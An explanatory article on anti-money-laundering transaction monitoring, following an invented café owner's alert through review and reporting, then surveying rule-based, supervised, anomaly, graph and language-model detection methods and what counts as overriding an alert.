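# Anti-money-laundering AI and who may override its alerts

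## From a payment to a suspicious activity report

Money laundering is the handling of criminal proceeds so that they look like lawful income. A drug dealer who tries to buy a house with a bag of cash invites questions about where it came from. If the dealer first deposits the cash in a bank as a restaurant's sales, it appears to have come from the restaurant. Schemes like this need bank accounts, so governments require banks to watch their customers' payments and report what looks suspicious. Banks do much of the watching with software, a practice known as transaction monitoring. The software originally used fixed rules and increasingly uses machine learning as well. When it finds something odd, it raises an alert for people to review.

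Most of the rules about interfering with alerts distinguish between independent people and those with an interest in the customer. A reviewer, meaning a compliance employee with no sales interest in the customer, may close an alert as not suspicious, and reviewers close most alerts that way. An account manager who earns a bonus on the same customer is not supposed to be able to get the alert dismissed. The rules do allow human judgement. A monitoring system that nobody could correct would send the authorities a great many reports about innocent customers.

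### Where the duty comes from

The common template comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF (2012) adopted its current Recommendations in February 2012, last amended them in June 2026, and lets each country adapt the measures to its own legal system. Under Recommendation 20, as reproduced by the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force (CFATF), countries should legally require financial institutions to report promptly when they suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds are the proceeds of crime. The reports go to the financial intelligence unit, the national agency that receives and analyses them.

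In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970 has required banks to report large cash transactions to the government from the start, and suspicious transactions since a 1992 amendment. In Britain, the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* puts the duty on individuals, so a bank employee who suspects a customer of laundering, or has reasonable grounds to, generally commits a crime by not reporting it. The European Union's Regulation 2024/1624 will apply from July 2027 and replace much national law with a single, directly binding rulebook. How much suspicion a bank needs before it must report varies somewhat from one law to the next.

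US requirements may also change. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US financial intelligence unit, and three regulators of banks and credit unions proposed in April 2026 that banks concentrate on higher-risk customers. The Federal Reserve made a similar proposal in July, under which its supervisors would pursue "significant or systemic" failures and focus less on isolated technical ones.

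### One café, step by step

Joan Pettifer is an invented customer who owns a café in an American town. For three years she has made two cash deposits a week into the café's account, totaling about $8,000. In May the weekly total rises to $24,000, in three deposits of about $8,000 each.

The teller sees one deposit at a time. None exceeds $10,000 in a day, the level above which a US bank must file a currency transaction report, a routine form that doesn't imply suspicion. A teller who found the pattern strange could refer it to the compliance department, but this one does not. Pettifer gets a receipt and the money is in her account. Transaction monitoring happens at this point, after the payment has gone through, according to the glossary of *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks.

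A few nights later the monitoring software processes the account. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the examination manual that US regulators share, gives examples of the filters that banks use. One picks out cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000. Another adds up smaller cash sums and is triggered when they reach, say, $30,000 in 15 days. More elaborate systems compare an account with its own past or with similar businesses. Pettifer's deposits would trigger most of these filters and produce an alert, which marks the account for a closer look. No one has reviewed the deposits yet, and nobody tells Pettifer about the alert. An inheritance or a house sale can make an account look just as unusual, so FFIEC does not count an alert as detection of suspicious activity.

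A reviewer in the compliance department opens the alert and sees the reason for it, the account's recent history, and what Pettifer told the bank about her business when she became a customer. If the file also held a lease for a second café that opened on 1 May, the reviewer would note the lease and clear the alert. The bank would file no report, and Pettifer would never learn of the alert. Clearing it would be an override, since a person would have reversed the system's verdict, and this is what the bank employs the reviewer to do.

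There is no lease, so the reviewer passes the case to an investigator, who in a small bank may be the same employee. The investigator also sees many months of statements, the other side of each transfer, company registers and press coverage. The café's card takings and its payments to the coffee roaster and the dairy have not changed since April. Most of the new money goes to a used-car dealer within two days of each deposit.

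Pettifer's account manager may know something useful, and the investigator can ask, but the account manager doesn't make the decision. FFIEC expects the business side of a bank to refer unusual activity to the staff whose job is to evaluate it. It also expects the bank to limit access to the monitoring system, and generally to require the compliance officer or senior management to approve changes. Approval by senior management can still create a conflict of interest, since senior managers can have revenue targets too.

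The investigator can also ask Pettifer about the deposits. According to the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which FinCEN issued with four other federal regulators, a bank may normally ask a customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds. So Pettifer gets a polite call about her cash deposits, with no mention of an alert, and she answers that business is good.

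The investigator's findings then go to the compliance officer, whom American banks call the BSA officer and British banks call the money laundering reporting officer, or MLRO. Some banks give the decision to a committee. For transactions like Pettifer's, the US duty to report starts at $5,000, provided the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that something is wrong with them. Three deposits under $10,000 are not enough on their own to establish this. NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) explains that a bank must report a run of such deposits as evasion only if it has grounds to think they were meant to evade the cash report. A busy café may take $8,000 between trips to the bank. Here the compliance officer also has the flat card takings and the car dealer to consider, and decides to report.

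Another compliance officer might have decided differently. FFIEC calls the decision whether to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to test the bank's process. Examiners should not criticise a decision against filing if the bank followed an established process, unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. The manual still calls for banks to record their reasons for not filing, but newer guidance has superseded it on this point. JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports* describes FinCEN's clarification that neither the Act nor its regulations require such a record. Omitting the record saves work but leaves less evidence for anyone who later wants to find out why a case went no further.

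An employee of a British bank meets the legal duty to report a suspicion by telling the money laundering reporting officer (MLRO), whom the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* calls the "nominated officer". Under section 331 of the Act, the nominated officer is then personally liable if they fail to pass a suspicious case on to the National Crime Agency, which houses the UK's financial intelligence unit.

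Pettifer's bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), which some countries call a suspicious transaction report. The bank sends it electronically to FinCEN, with a written account of what it saw and why it seemed wrong. It must file within 30 calendar days of its review finding the activity suspicious, or within 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. It does not have to establish what crime is behind the money, because that is law enforcement's job. Federal law protects the bank and its staff from civil suits over the report. If the deposits continue, the bank can monitor them for 90 days and then has 30 more to file again.

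Pettifer hears nothing about this. The bank notifies its directors that it has filed SARs. However, under the FFIEC manual, if the suspect is a director or the bank's president, the bank should not notify that person but should inform senior people who are not involved.

### Alerts, reports, blocks and closures

At the end of this, Pettifer can still use her account. People often assume otherwise because they confuse four things. An alert is internal to the bank and has no effect on the customer by itself. A SAR informs the authorities but does not freeze anything. A payment block stops or delays a particular transaction. An account closure ends the relationship, and is a separate decision the bank makes under its own criteria.

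The four can occur in almost any combination. The police sometimes want a suspect's account to stay open so that they can follow the money, and FFIEC advises banks to get such requests in writing but leaves the decision to the bank. A bank can also close an account over bounced cheques without filing a SAR. In Britain a SAR and a delay often occur together, because a bank that fears committing an offence by moving the money can ask the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering" and hold the payment while it waits. The separation matters for who may override what, because releasing a blocked payment does not withdraw a report, and declining to close an account does not clear an alert.

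Card-fraud detection and sanctions screening are easily confused with money-laundering monitoring. Card-fraud detection looks for thieves using a customer's card, usually within seconds, before the payment completes. The customer is the likely victim and can often clear the warning herself by confirming the purchase on her phone. In money-laundering monitoring she is the possible suspect, so she cannot close the alert herself, and the reviewer weighs what she says as evidence. Sanctions screening compares names with government lists of people and organisations the bank may not deal with. A reviewer can dismiss a false match between two people with similar names, but the bank must act on a true match even if nothing about the payment looks suspicious. Fraud can also lead to a SAR, and FFIEC wants banks with separate fraud and BSA departments to make sure the two communicate.

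### Right and wrong alerts

A false positive is an alert on activity that is not money laundering. A monitoring system's precision is the share of its alerts that are right, and its recall is the share of real cases it flags.

An imaginary bank has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 launder money. Its software raises alerts on 1,000 customers, and 60 of them are launderers. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. Recall, the share of launderers caught, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The other 940 alerts are false positives, and the software has missed 40 launderers. If the bank lowers its cash threshold and gets 3,000 more alerts, which catch 20 more launderers, recall rises to 80% and precision falls to 2%. Banks constantly face this trade-off, and the Wolfsberg Group argues that a system built to miss nothing is likely to be ineffective.

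A real bank never sees the number 100, because it does not know which customers launder money. In practice, it counts an alert as a false positive when a reviewer has cleared it. Precision in this sense measures agreement with the reviewers, so a launderer who is wrongly cleared is counted as another false alarm. Recall is even harder to measure, because the bank has no record of the cases that everyone missed. The Wolfsberg Group suggests a partial check, which is to count how many of the SARs that began elsewhere, for instance with a teller's suspicion, involved activity the software had failed to flag.

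### Why the reports are secret

Tipping off is the offence of revealing to a customer that a report has gone to the authorities or may go to them. The most obvious reason to prohibit it is that a launderer who learns of a report can move the money and destroy the records. FinCEN's *Maintaining the Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010) adds that leaks would discourage banks from reporting and could endanger the people who file. The advisory listed the penalties at the time as up to $100,000 per violation in civil cases, and up to $250,000 and five years in prison in criminal cases. Secrecy also protects the review, because the customer has the most at stake in the decision but has no reason to pressure the people making it without knowing that a case is open.

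The British offence is narrower in that the disclosure must be likely to prejudice an investigation, but wider in that section 333A of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* covers a report that has only gone as far as the bank's own MLRO. The maximum sentence is two years. Mishcon de Reya's *R v Osmond [2026]* (2026) describes the 2026 case in which the Court of Appeal first considered the offence. A solicitor had told a client that the Serious Fraud Office was asking about a property loan, and received a nine-month suspended sentence for this and for forging a letter. His lawyers argued that he had learned of the inquiry from the investigators and not from his own business, but the court held that the source made no difference.

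American banks must keep secret a SAR and anything that would reveal its existence, but not the underlying facts. FinCEN and the other regulators accept that a prudent customer may guess from those facts that a SAR was filed. Banks have sometimes gone further than the law requires and told customers nothing. If Pettifer's bank closes her account, it may tell her that it did so because of suspected fraud or other suspicious activity, but it may not tell her whether it filed a SAR. So if she had an innocent explanation but gave it badly on the telephone, she has no way to correct a report that she does not know about.

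## How detection models find and rank suspicious activity

The alert on Joan Pettifer's café came from fixed filters on cash deposits. The bank could also have found the account by comparing it with accounts that reviewers reported in the past, by measuring how much it differs from other cafés' accounts, or by following the money to the car dealer. Each method takes data about a customer, an account or a payment and returns a yes or a no. Most of the newer ones compute a score first. In *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, Jensen and Iosifidis (2022) write the score as a probability, P(y = 1 | x), where x is the data the software has about a transaction and y = 1 means that the bank should report it. The bank chooses a threshold, and a transaction that scores above it becomes an alert.

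Banks can use a detection model's score to raise alerts, to rank alerts from an older system so that reviewers open the most suspicious cases first, or to clear alerts automatically, closing the low-scoring ones without human review. Ranking leaves the decision with independent reviewers, as long as they reach the end of the queue. Automatic clearing is an override because it reverses another system's decision to flag the activity. People's only role in it is to turn it on and set the score below which alerts are closed.

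### Fixed rules

A rule raises an alert when a few numbers from an account meet a preset condition. For example, one filter has a $30,000 limit on an account's cash total over 15 days. Pettifer's café used to total about $16,000, but in May it reaches about $48,000 and triggers an alert. A reviewer can immediately see why. But the rule would also flag a café that had just opened a second branch, because the condition doesn't account for branches.

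Most alerts from such systems do not lead to a report. According to Jensen and Iosifidis, more than 98% of alerts are false positives in some cases. According to *Data-driven effort strengthens the fight against money laundering*, by Denmark's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, only about 5% of the automated alarms at one large Danish bank in 2019 ended in a report.

Launderers who learn a rule's threshold can also evade it by splitting a large sum into small ones, a practice known as smurfing. *Searching for Smurfs* (2025) presents a statistical test of whether launderers have learned the threshold. The test found no sign of this in real data, which is mildly reassuring but cannot prove that the rules work. Thresholds are also a weak point inside the bank, because a person who can raise the $30,000 limit to $60,000 can prevent Pettifer's alert from being generated without touching the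 alert queue.

### Models trained on past reviews

A supervised model is trained on a table of the bank's past transactions. Each row is one transaction, with many columns of facts about it and a last column recording whether the bank reported it. Training software searches the table for combinations of facts that separate the reported transactions from the rest. The trained model then gives each new transaction a score.

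The simplest version is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether an account's cash income has more than doubled in a month, and the second whether most of the new money left within two days. Suppose 200 past alerts got a yes to both, and the bank reported 30 of them. Pettifer's café also gets two yeses, so its score is 30 out of 200, or 15%. One tree is usually too crude. Most of the studies below use gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small trees and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

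The best-documented test on real bank data is *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020), which used anonymised records from DNB, Norway's largest bank, where two of the five authors worked. The researchers sorted transactions from April 2014 to December 2016 into four groups: ordinary ones that nobody had checked, alerts that staff closed after a brief look, alerts that staff fully investigated but the bank did not report, and transactions that the bank reported. They trained the model on data up to June 2016, which included 603 reported transactions, and tested it on the following six months, which had 147 reported transactions among 4,967.

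Each transaction came with 1,767 variables. Of these, 1,716 summarised the sender's and receiver's last two months of payments, by currency and type. Thirty described the parties, including their age group, nationality, industry and past bankruptcies, and three described the transaction itself. The remaining 18 recorded how often the parties' earlier transactions had led to an alert, a case or a report.

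Jullum and colleagues found that a model ranks alerts better when its training data includes alerts that staff have cleared. Earlier researchers had often left these out and used random customers as examples of innocent activity. The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random reported transaction scores higher than a random unreported one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Among alerts alone, the AUC was 0.82 when the training data included cleared alerts and 0.71 when it did not. Cleared alerts look a lot like reported ones, and a model trained without them gives them high scores. Jullum and colleagues suspect that some banks do not store cleared alerts.

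Jullum and colleagues also calculated how much checking the model would save. DNB's staff had manually checked 51.5% of the transactions in the test set. To find 95% of the 147 reported cases, missing about 7, the bank would need to check the top 31.5% of the model's ranking. That is 36% less work than 95% of the checks its staff had done. On the same basis, finding 80% of the cases, and missing about 29, would take 51% less work. Half the test set was ordinary transactions the researchers had added, so these percentages would not carry over exactly to a working bank, where they expected somewhat better results.

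### How much work a better ranking saves

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) reports much larger savings. Mobile money lets people pay each other by phone without a bank account, and Rwanda's providers handle huge numbers of small payments. The study used SAML-D, a synthetic data set of 9.5 million transactions, and included no Rwandan payments. About one in a thousand of the transactions is laundering, spread over 17 types of scheme. Nahimana and Gaba trained their models on the earlier transactions and tested them on the last 1.43 million, which contained about 1,697 cases of laundering.

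For comparison, Nahimana and Gaba wrote a simple set of rules that flagged unusually large payments and payments between banks in different countries. The rules produced 152,464 alerts, of which 525 were correct. A gradient-boosting model called LightGBM, with its threshold set so that about nine in ten alerts would be correct, produced 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct. Nahimana and Gaba then estimated the staff each system would need, assuming 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours a day. They label the payment volumes and other assumptions as hypothetical.

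| Payments per day (hypothetical) | Alerts per day, rules | Alerts per day, LightGBM | Analysts needed, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 106,600 | 51 | 2.8 |
| 5 million | 533,000 | 255 | 14.2 |
| 10 million | 1,066,000 | 510 | 28.3 |

The paper calls the staffing for the rules "infeasible", which is fair, since 5 million payments a day would require about 178,000 hours of review every day. A team of fourteen can handle LightGBM's alerts, but that is because the model misses most of the laundering. It found under 4%, compared with 31% for the rules.

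Other figures in the same study allow a fairer comparison. If analysts checked the 5% of transactions that LightGBM scored highest, they would find 34% of the laundering. The rules flagged nearly 11% of transactions and found slightly less. The model therefore achieves roughly equal detection with a little under half the alerts, a reduction similar to the one at DNB. At 5 million payments a day, analysts would still have 250,000 alerts to check, which would take more than 80,000 hours. This comparison still favors the model, because a bank with years of experience would have better rules than those in the study.

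Of the 1,633 laundering transactions that the model missed at the strict threshold, 1,034 were between 1,000 and 10,000 currency units, a range that would include Pettifer's $8,000 deposits. Nahimana and Gaba explain that payments of this size are neither large enough nor rare enough to stand out from ordinary trade.

### What a model learns from reviewers

The last column of the training table records the bank's decision to report rather than proof of laundering, which a bank seldom gets. Jensen and Iosifidis note that banks generally receive little feedback on the reports they file. Jullum and colleagues deliberately trained their model to predict suspicion, since that is what a bank has to judge. This is a sensible choice, but a model with a perfect score would match all of the reviewers' decisions, including the wrong ones.

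Suppose reviewers have for years cleared alerts on used-car dealers because the trade normally handles a lot of cash. The training data then contain hundreds of dealers marked as innocent, and the model gives the next one a low score. Some of the earlier dealers may have been laundering money, but the data would not show it.

Accounts that no one has reviewed cause a different problem. Jensen and Iosifidis set out what must be true for a model trained only on flagged customers to work on everyone else. Let s = 1 mean that the old system flagged a customer. The first condition is

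P(y = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x, s = 1)

The first condition is that, among customers who look the same in the data, those the old system flagged are no more likely to deserve a report than those it did not flag. The second is that the old system must have had some chance of flagging every kind of customer who could deserve a report. A scheme that the old rules could never catch breaks this second condition. The model has no examples of the scheme, so its score for a customer using it is a guess.

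Adding ordinary customers to the training data, as Jullum and colleagues did, helps with this, but it meant treating all of those customers as legitimate when nobody had checked them. That assumption is nearly always right for a random customer. Where it is wrong, the model learns to give a launderer a low score.

Old decisions can also enter a model twice. In the DNB study they served as the outcomes to predict, and the parties' earlier alerts and reports also served as inputs. One reviewer's mistake about a customer could therefore affect that customer's later scores directly, as well as the scores of similar customers. Improper closures can have the same effect, because an alert that an account manager talked a reviewer into closing looks the same in the training data as one closed honestly. None of these studies measured how much damage this does, but it is a reason, separate from the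 individual case, to keep people with a stake in the outcome away from alerts.

One partial remedy is to choose some accounts for review based on how much the results would improve the model. Jensen and Iosifidis describe an experiment in which Deng and colleagues chose accounts this way and did significantly better than random selection, though they had only 92 investigated accounts.

Researchers often avoid the problem by inventing the data, so that they know exactly which customers are laundering money. Banks also have good reason not to publish real payments, which can reveal a customer's religion, politics or sexuality. In *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023) instead fitted a statistical model to 20,000 real alerts on private customers of Spar Nord, a Danish bank where several of them worked. They used the model to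 generate 20,000 artificial alerts with more than 16 million transactions. The data set, SynthAML, marks each alert as reported or dismissed, so it imitates the reviewers' decisions, probably including some of their oversights. Jensen and colleagues warn that it excludes customers who never had an alert.

Jensen and colleagues also measured how well results on the artificial alerts carry over to real ones. Models trained on Spar Nord's real alerts from 2020 reached an AUC of up to 0.76 on the real alerts from 2021, while the best model trained on the artificial alerts reached 0.64 on the same test. The models ranked in the same order on artificial and real test data. They take this as a sign that comparisons on SynthAML are informative, but the scores themselves are clearly less informative.

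### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector uses the same facts about accounts but no past decisions. It scores each account by how unusual it is. A common type, the isolation forest, repeatedly cuts the data at random and counts how many cuts it takes to separate an account from all the others. Unusual accounts take far fewer cuts than ordinary ones. Among 5,000 cafés, one cut might leave Pettifer's in a group with a dozen others whose cash deposits tripled in a month, and a second might separate it from that group because most of its money left within two days.

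Another version, the autoencoder, compresses each account's data into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. It rebuilds common patterns well and rare ones badly, so a large error marks an unusual account. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a Brazilian study that applied an autoencoder to 819,990 firms and flagged 20 exporters as high-risk.

Because these methods use no past decisions, they cannot inherit the reviewers' blind spots. The trouble is that most unusual behaviour is innocent.

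Project Hertha, an experiment by the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, measured the difference. According to BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, the project simulated a year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks and 308 million transactions. The simulation included 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. The tests used no real customer data, although the team had trained its simulator on anonymised bank records. The simulated data also had no business accounts, so it included no café like Pettifer's.

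Each model flagged the 1% of accounts that it scored as riskiest. With only the data that a payment system's operator can see, a supervised model found 39% of the illicit accounts and an anomaly detector found 6%. The supervised model still did better, by 31% to 5%, when the team kept three of the ten scheme types out of the training data to test it on schemes it had not seen. Between 92% and 95% of the anomaly detector's flags were wrong.

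Nahimana and Gaba found similar results. At about one alert per 10,000 transactions, fewer than 1% of the isolation forest's alerts were correct, compared with 27% of the autoencoder's. Both models did worse than the supervised models.

These comparisons probably overstate how well supervised models would perform at a bank. In a simulation, they train on data that correctly identifies every launderer, but at a bank they would train on reviewers' decisions, which include mistakes. This difference doesn't affect anomaly detectors, because they don't train on such labels. The Hertha team still sees a role for anomaly detectors where a bank has no past cases to learn from or where criminals change their methods, but advises using them with care.

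### Networks of accounts

A graph model treats accounts as points and payments as arrows between them. It takes a list of who paid whom, how much and when, and can score a payment, an account or a group of accounts. In Pettifer's case, the café's own figures show that money arrives in cash and leaves quickly. The graph might show that six other cash businesses also pay the same car dealer within two days of each deposit, even though each of the seven accounts could look tolerable by itself.

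Tariq and Hassani (2026), in *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation*, describe one way to build such a model. They work at ING, a Dutch bank, and at Eindhoven University of Technology. Their system first measures how strongly two accounts are connected. It calculates the amount sent from one to the other as a fraction of the sender's total payments and as a fraction of the receiver's total receipts, then adds the two fractions. If the café paid the dealer $20,000 out of total payments of $40,000, and the dealer received $100,000 in all, the strength is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. A launderer who uses a very busy middleman can shrink one of the fractions but not both.

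The system then groups closely connected accounts and follows money through several steps. It looks for accounts where flows begin, accounts that mostly pass money on, and accounts where flows end. These measurements become extra columns in the training table of an ordinary supervised model.

Tariq and Hassani tested the system on six sets of synthetic payments from IBM. They report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. In one of the harder sets, where about one payment in 2,000 was laundering, a model given only the details of each payment scored zero. Adding all the network measurements raised the score to 43%, and in an easier set it raised the score from 48% to 79%. The only real data came from the cryptocurrency Ethereum and was labeled for phishing, a kind of fraud, so those results are weak evidence of how well the system detects laundering.

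Other researchers have tried graphs on real bank data. Jensen and Iosifidis describe *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021), which used 500,000 flagged transactions from an undisclosed bank, about 3% of them labeled truly suspicious. Adding a measure of how close an account is to known illicit accounts improved the results, but it also disadvantages people who happen to deal with a suspect. *Enhancing Anti-Money Laundering Efforts with Network-Based Algorithms* (2024) describes work at Rabobank, another Dutch bank, on a graph method that needs no flagged accounts. The method picks out transactions that threshold rules do not report, and a bank can then pass them to its other models.

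Detection models are limited mainly by the fact that a bank sees only payments to or from its own customers. Danmarks Nationalbank gives the example of a scheme that sends money from one bank to an account at another, where several accomplices withdraw it in small amounts of cash. The first bank cannot see the withdrawals, and the second cannot tell that they all came from a single payment.

Project Hertha tested whether a payment system operator could help banks find illicit accounts. The operator sees transfers between all the banks but knows little about the people who make them. On their own, the simulated banks found 44% of illicit accounts and the operator found 39%. When the banks added the operator's risk scores to their own models, they found 49%. The BIS Innovation Hub correctly reports this as a 12% improvement in relative terms, which means the banks found five more of every hundred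 illicit accounts. For unfamiliar types of scheme, the share rose from 33% to 41%. The arrangement works only if banks keep telling the operator how their investigations ended. The report says this feedback would need safeguards against tipping off, and it leaves the legal questions open.

### Language-model agents

The methods described so far return a score or a flag, and a reviewer then has to open the file, read it and write up the case. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can do part of this work. They take an alert and a set of documents, such as the customer's profile, recent payments and the bank's policies, and produce text such as a summary, a draft SAR or a recommendation to clear the alert.

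*AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) reviews a proposed system in which one model flags a transaction and a language model then drafts an explanation that cites the relevant regulation. A person must still review the draft before the bank files anything. For the café, the draft might give the dates and amounts of the deposits, show that card takings stayed flat, and list the payments to the dealer. If the amounts are correct, the draft would save the investigator an hour of typing.

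Language models can state invented facts fluently. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system designed to limit this. The system first gathers a small set of evidence about the alert and numbers each item. The language model then recommends dismissing the alert, monitoring the customer or escalating the case, and must cite an item for each factual claim. It must also list the evidence against its recommendation and any missing information. A separate program checks that the cited items exist and that dates and amounts match, and sends faulty answers back for correction.

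Torres and colleagues call the final step a counterfactual check. If Pettifer's file did contain a lease for a second café, and the model cited it as the reason to recommend dismissal, the system would remove the lease and run the case again. If the model still recommended dismissal, the lease would not be the real reason.

The test data were synthetic, mainly SynthAML and a simulator called AMLSim. SynthAML has no customer profiles or names of counterparties, and Torres and colleagues had to write policy documents and generate case notes for the system to retrieve. The evidence was therefore tidier than a real bank's files are likely to be. They compared six systems on how well they picked out the alerts that deserved escalation:

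| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Supervised model | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Graph model | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Same, with counterfactual checks | 0.53 | 0.75 |

On its own, the language model did worse than an ordinary supervised model, and 38% of its citations referred to evidence that did not exist. That share fell to 4% with retrieval and to 2% with the counterfactual checks. In tests that removed a key piece of evidence, the full system adjusted properly 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the language model alone. In the 24% of tests where the full system did not adjust properly, the explanation that a reviewer reads may have little to do with how the model reached its recommendation.

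### Clearing without a person

Torres and colleagues built their system to advise an analyst. A bank could make it close alerts with very little extra engineering, by acting automatically on every "dismiss". The full system failed to escalate a quarter of the alerts that should have been escalated. If its decisions had been automatic, it would have sent some of these to monitoring and closed the rest, with a well-written explanation for each.

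How many correct alerts a bank loses depends on the threshold. In the Rwandan study, the rules raised 525 correct alerts. If a bank used LightGBM at the strict threshold to clear the rules' alerts, it would close at least 461 of those 525. A bank would presumably choose a more cautious threshold for this job. At DNB, one threshold would still have lost 5% of reported cases, and the reported cases include only those that DNB's own staff had recognised.

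Whether software clears an alert or never raises it affects what a bank can show an auditor, though the customer gets the same result. Nahimana and Gaba propose four bands of scores. Nobody opens a case for the lowest band, an analyst makes a quick check of the next, and higher scores lead to a full review or a fast decision on reporting. If such a model replaces the rules, payments in the lowest band never become alerts, and the bank has no decision to show an auditor. If it scores alerts that the rules have raised, each low score closes an existing alert, and the bank can keep a record of it.

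If a bank adds automatically closed alerts to the training data as innocent cases without inspecting them, the model is trained on its own earlier decisions. Its agreement with the data will then rise whether or not it has improved. Independent reviewers can guard against this by checking a random sample of closed alerts and correcting the labels.

Tariq and Hassani oppose removing people from alert review. They propose their model as a second stage that corrects the mistakes of a cautious rules system and so reduces analysts' workload. They warn that heavy automation without people to validate alerts can make regulatory fines more likely. They also see no need to rush, since the deadlines for suspicious activity reports (SARs) allow weeks for a decision.

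A model that clears alerts has no financial stake in a customer, but the people who choose its threshold and decide which alerts it may close may have one. An account manager who pressures a reviewer can get one alert closed, while an executive with a revenue target and control of the threshold could get thousands closed, each of which would look like a neutral technical result.

### What banks use

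Banks publish little about the systems they run. Jullum and colleagues noted that many commercial products are proprietary and often opaque even to regulators. Reviews of the field suggest that banks still rely on rules for much of their detection. El Harras and Salahddine (2025), in *Tracking financial crime through code and law*, cite 2024 research on industry views and conclude that replacing rules with machine learning is still more of an aspiration than a reality. Nahimana and Gaba describe a gradual shift in which banks first used machine learning to rank the alerts that rules had raised, and some later used it for ranking without the rules.

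At the Danish bank Spar Nord, both rules and models generated alerts in 2020 and 2021, and bank officers decided whether to dismiss or report them. Jyske Bank, also Danish, says in an undated statement, *Automated transaction monitoring*, that it gets more than 1,000 alarms a month and that employees investigate them.

There is little public evidence that any named bank was letting an AI agent close alerts unattended by late 2026. Torres and colleagues tested recommendations on synthetic alerts, and Tariq and Hassani's design keeps analysts in place. Neither shows what a bank does in production. Some banks may have gone further than they have disclosed.

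One reason for this kind of secrecy is that a launderer who knows how a system works can try to avoid it. But Jensen and colleagues argue that banks should design their systems on the assumption that criminals already know how they work, because insiders have repeatedly given criminals information about banks' controls. They think the lack of public data mostly holds back the people trying to build better systems.

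## What counts as overriding an alert

Suppose a reviewer finds a lease for a second café in Joan Pettifer's file and clears the alert on her account. Suppose instead that Pettifer's account manager, who would lose a bonus if Pettifer left the bank, persuades a colleague to delete the alert. The bank sends no report in either case. A rule about overrides has to permit the reviewer's decision and prevent the account manager's, so it needs a definition that covers both and a way to tell them apart.

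### A definition

A person overrides an anti-money-laundering system when, with the system still in use, they stop an alert from having its normal effect or reverse the system's verdict on a customer or payment. Normally, an alert leads an independent person to examine the activity, and the bank reports it if the suspicion holds up. Deleting an alert unread is an override because it prevents that examination. Clearing an alert after a proper examination also counts because it reverses the system's verdict, as does reporting a customer whom the system passed as safe.

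The definition of an override has to include preventing an alert that the system would have raised under its existing settings. Otherwise, raising a threshold to keep an alert from appearing would not count.

US bank regulators defined overrides more narrowly in 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models. In the version published by the federal deposit insurer, FDIC (2024), an override happens when a model's users rely on their own expertise to disregard, change or reverse its output. This covers the reviewer with the lease but not an account manager protecting a bonus, who is not exercising expert judgment about laundering.

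The regulators expected overrides with virtually any model and wanted banks to track them, because a high override rate is often a sign that the model needs rebuilding. That inference is weaker for transaction monitoring, because an alert only flags activity for a closer look. At the large Danish bank where about 5% of alarms ended in a report, staff in effect overrode the other 95%. The bank's rules may well have been poor, but the override rate alone doesn't prove that.

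In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, refers to "overlays" and adjustments, which are corrections to a model or its output, but has no passage on overrides. It excludes simple fixed rules as well as generative and agentic AI. It would therefore cover a statistical model that scored Pettifer's account, but not the cash filter that flagged her or a language model that recommended clearing the alert.

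People can also override a system by changing its inputs. A credit-rating rule from CBB, Bahrain's central bank, requires banks to monitor cases where staff excluded variables or altered inputs, as well as cases where they overrode the rating itself. Staff could alter the inputs to transaction monitoring in the same way. If the account manager recorded Pettifer's café as a wholesaler that expects $100,000 a month in cash, her deposits would look ordinary, even though nobody had changed an alert or a threshold. FFIEC wants banks to define clearly who may change these profiles.

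A customer who splits up deposits to stay under the limit evades the system but does not override it, because the system still treats each deposit as the bank intended.

### Who, when and in which direction

Whether an override is acceptable depends mostly on who makes it, at what stage, and whether it dismisses a suspicion or raises one.

The people involved are customers, front-line employees such as tellers and account managers, executives, reviewers and compliance officers. Job titles are only a rough guide to who has a personal interest in an alert's outcome, since a compliance officer whose pay rose with the bank's revenue would have one too. British rules try to protect the independence of one such officer, the money laundering reporting officer (MLRO). According to industry guidance for British financial firms (JMLSG, 2026), the financial regulator must approve each MLRO individually,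 and the MLRO must have direct access to the regulator and the authority to act independently.

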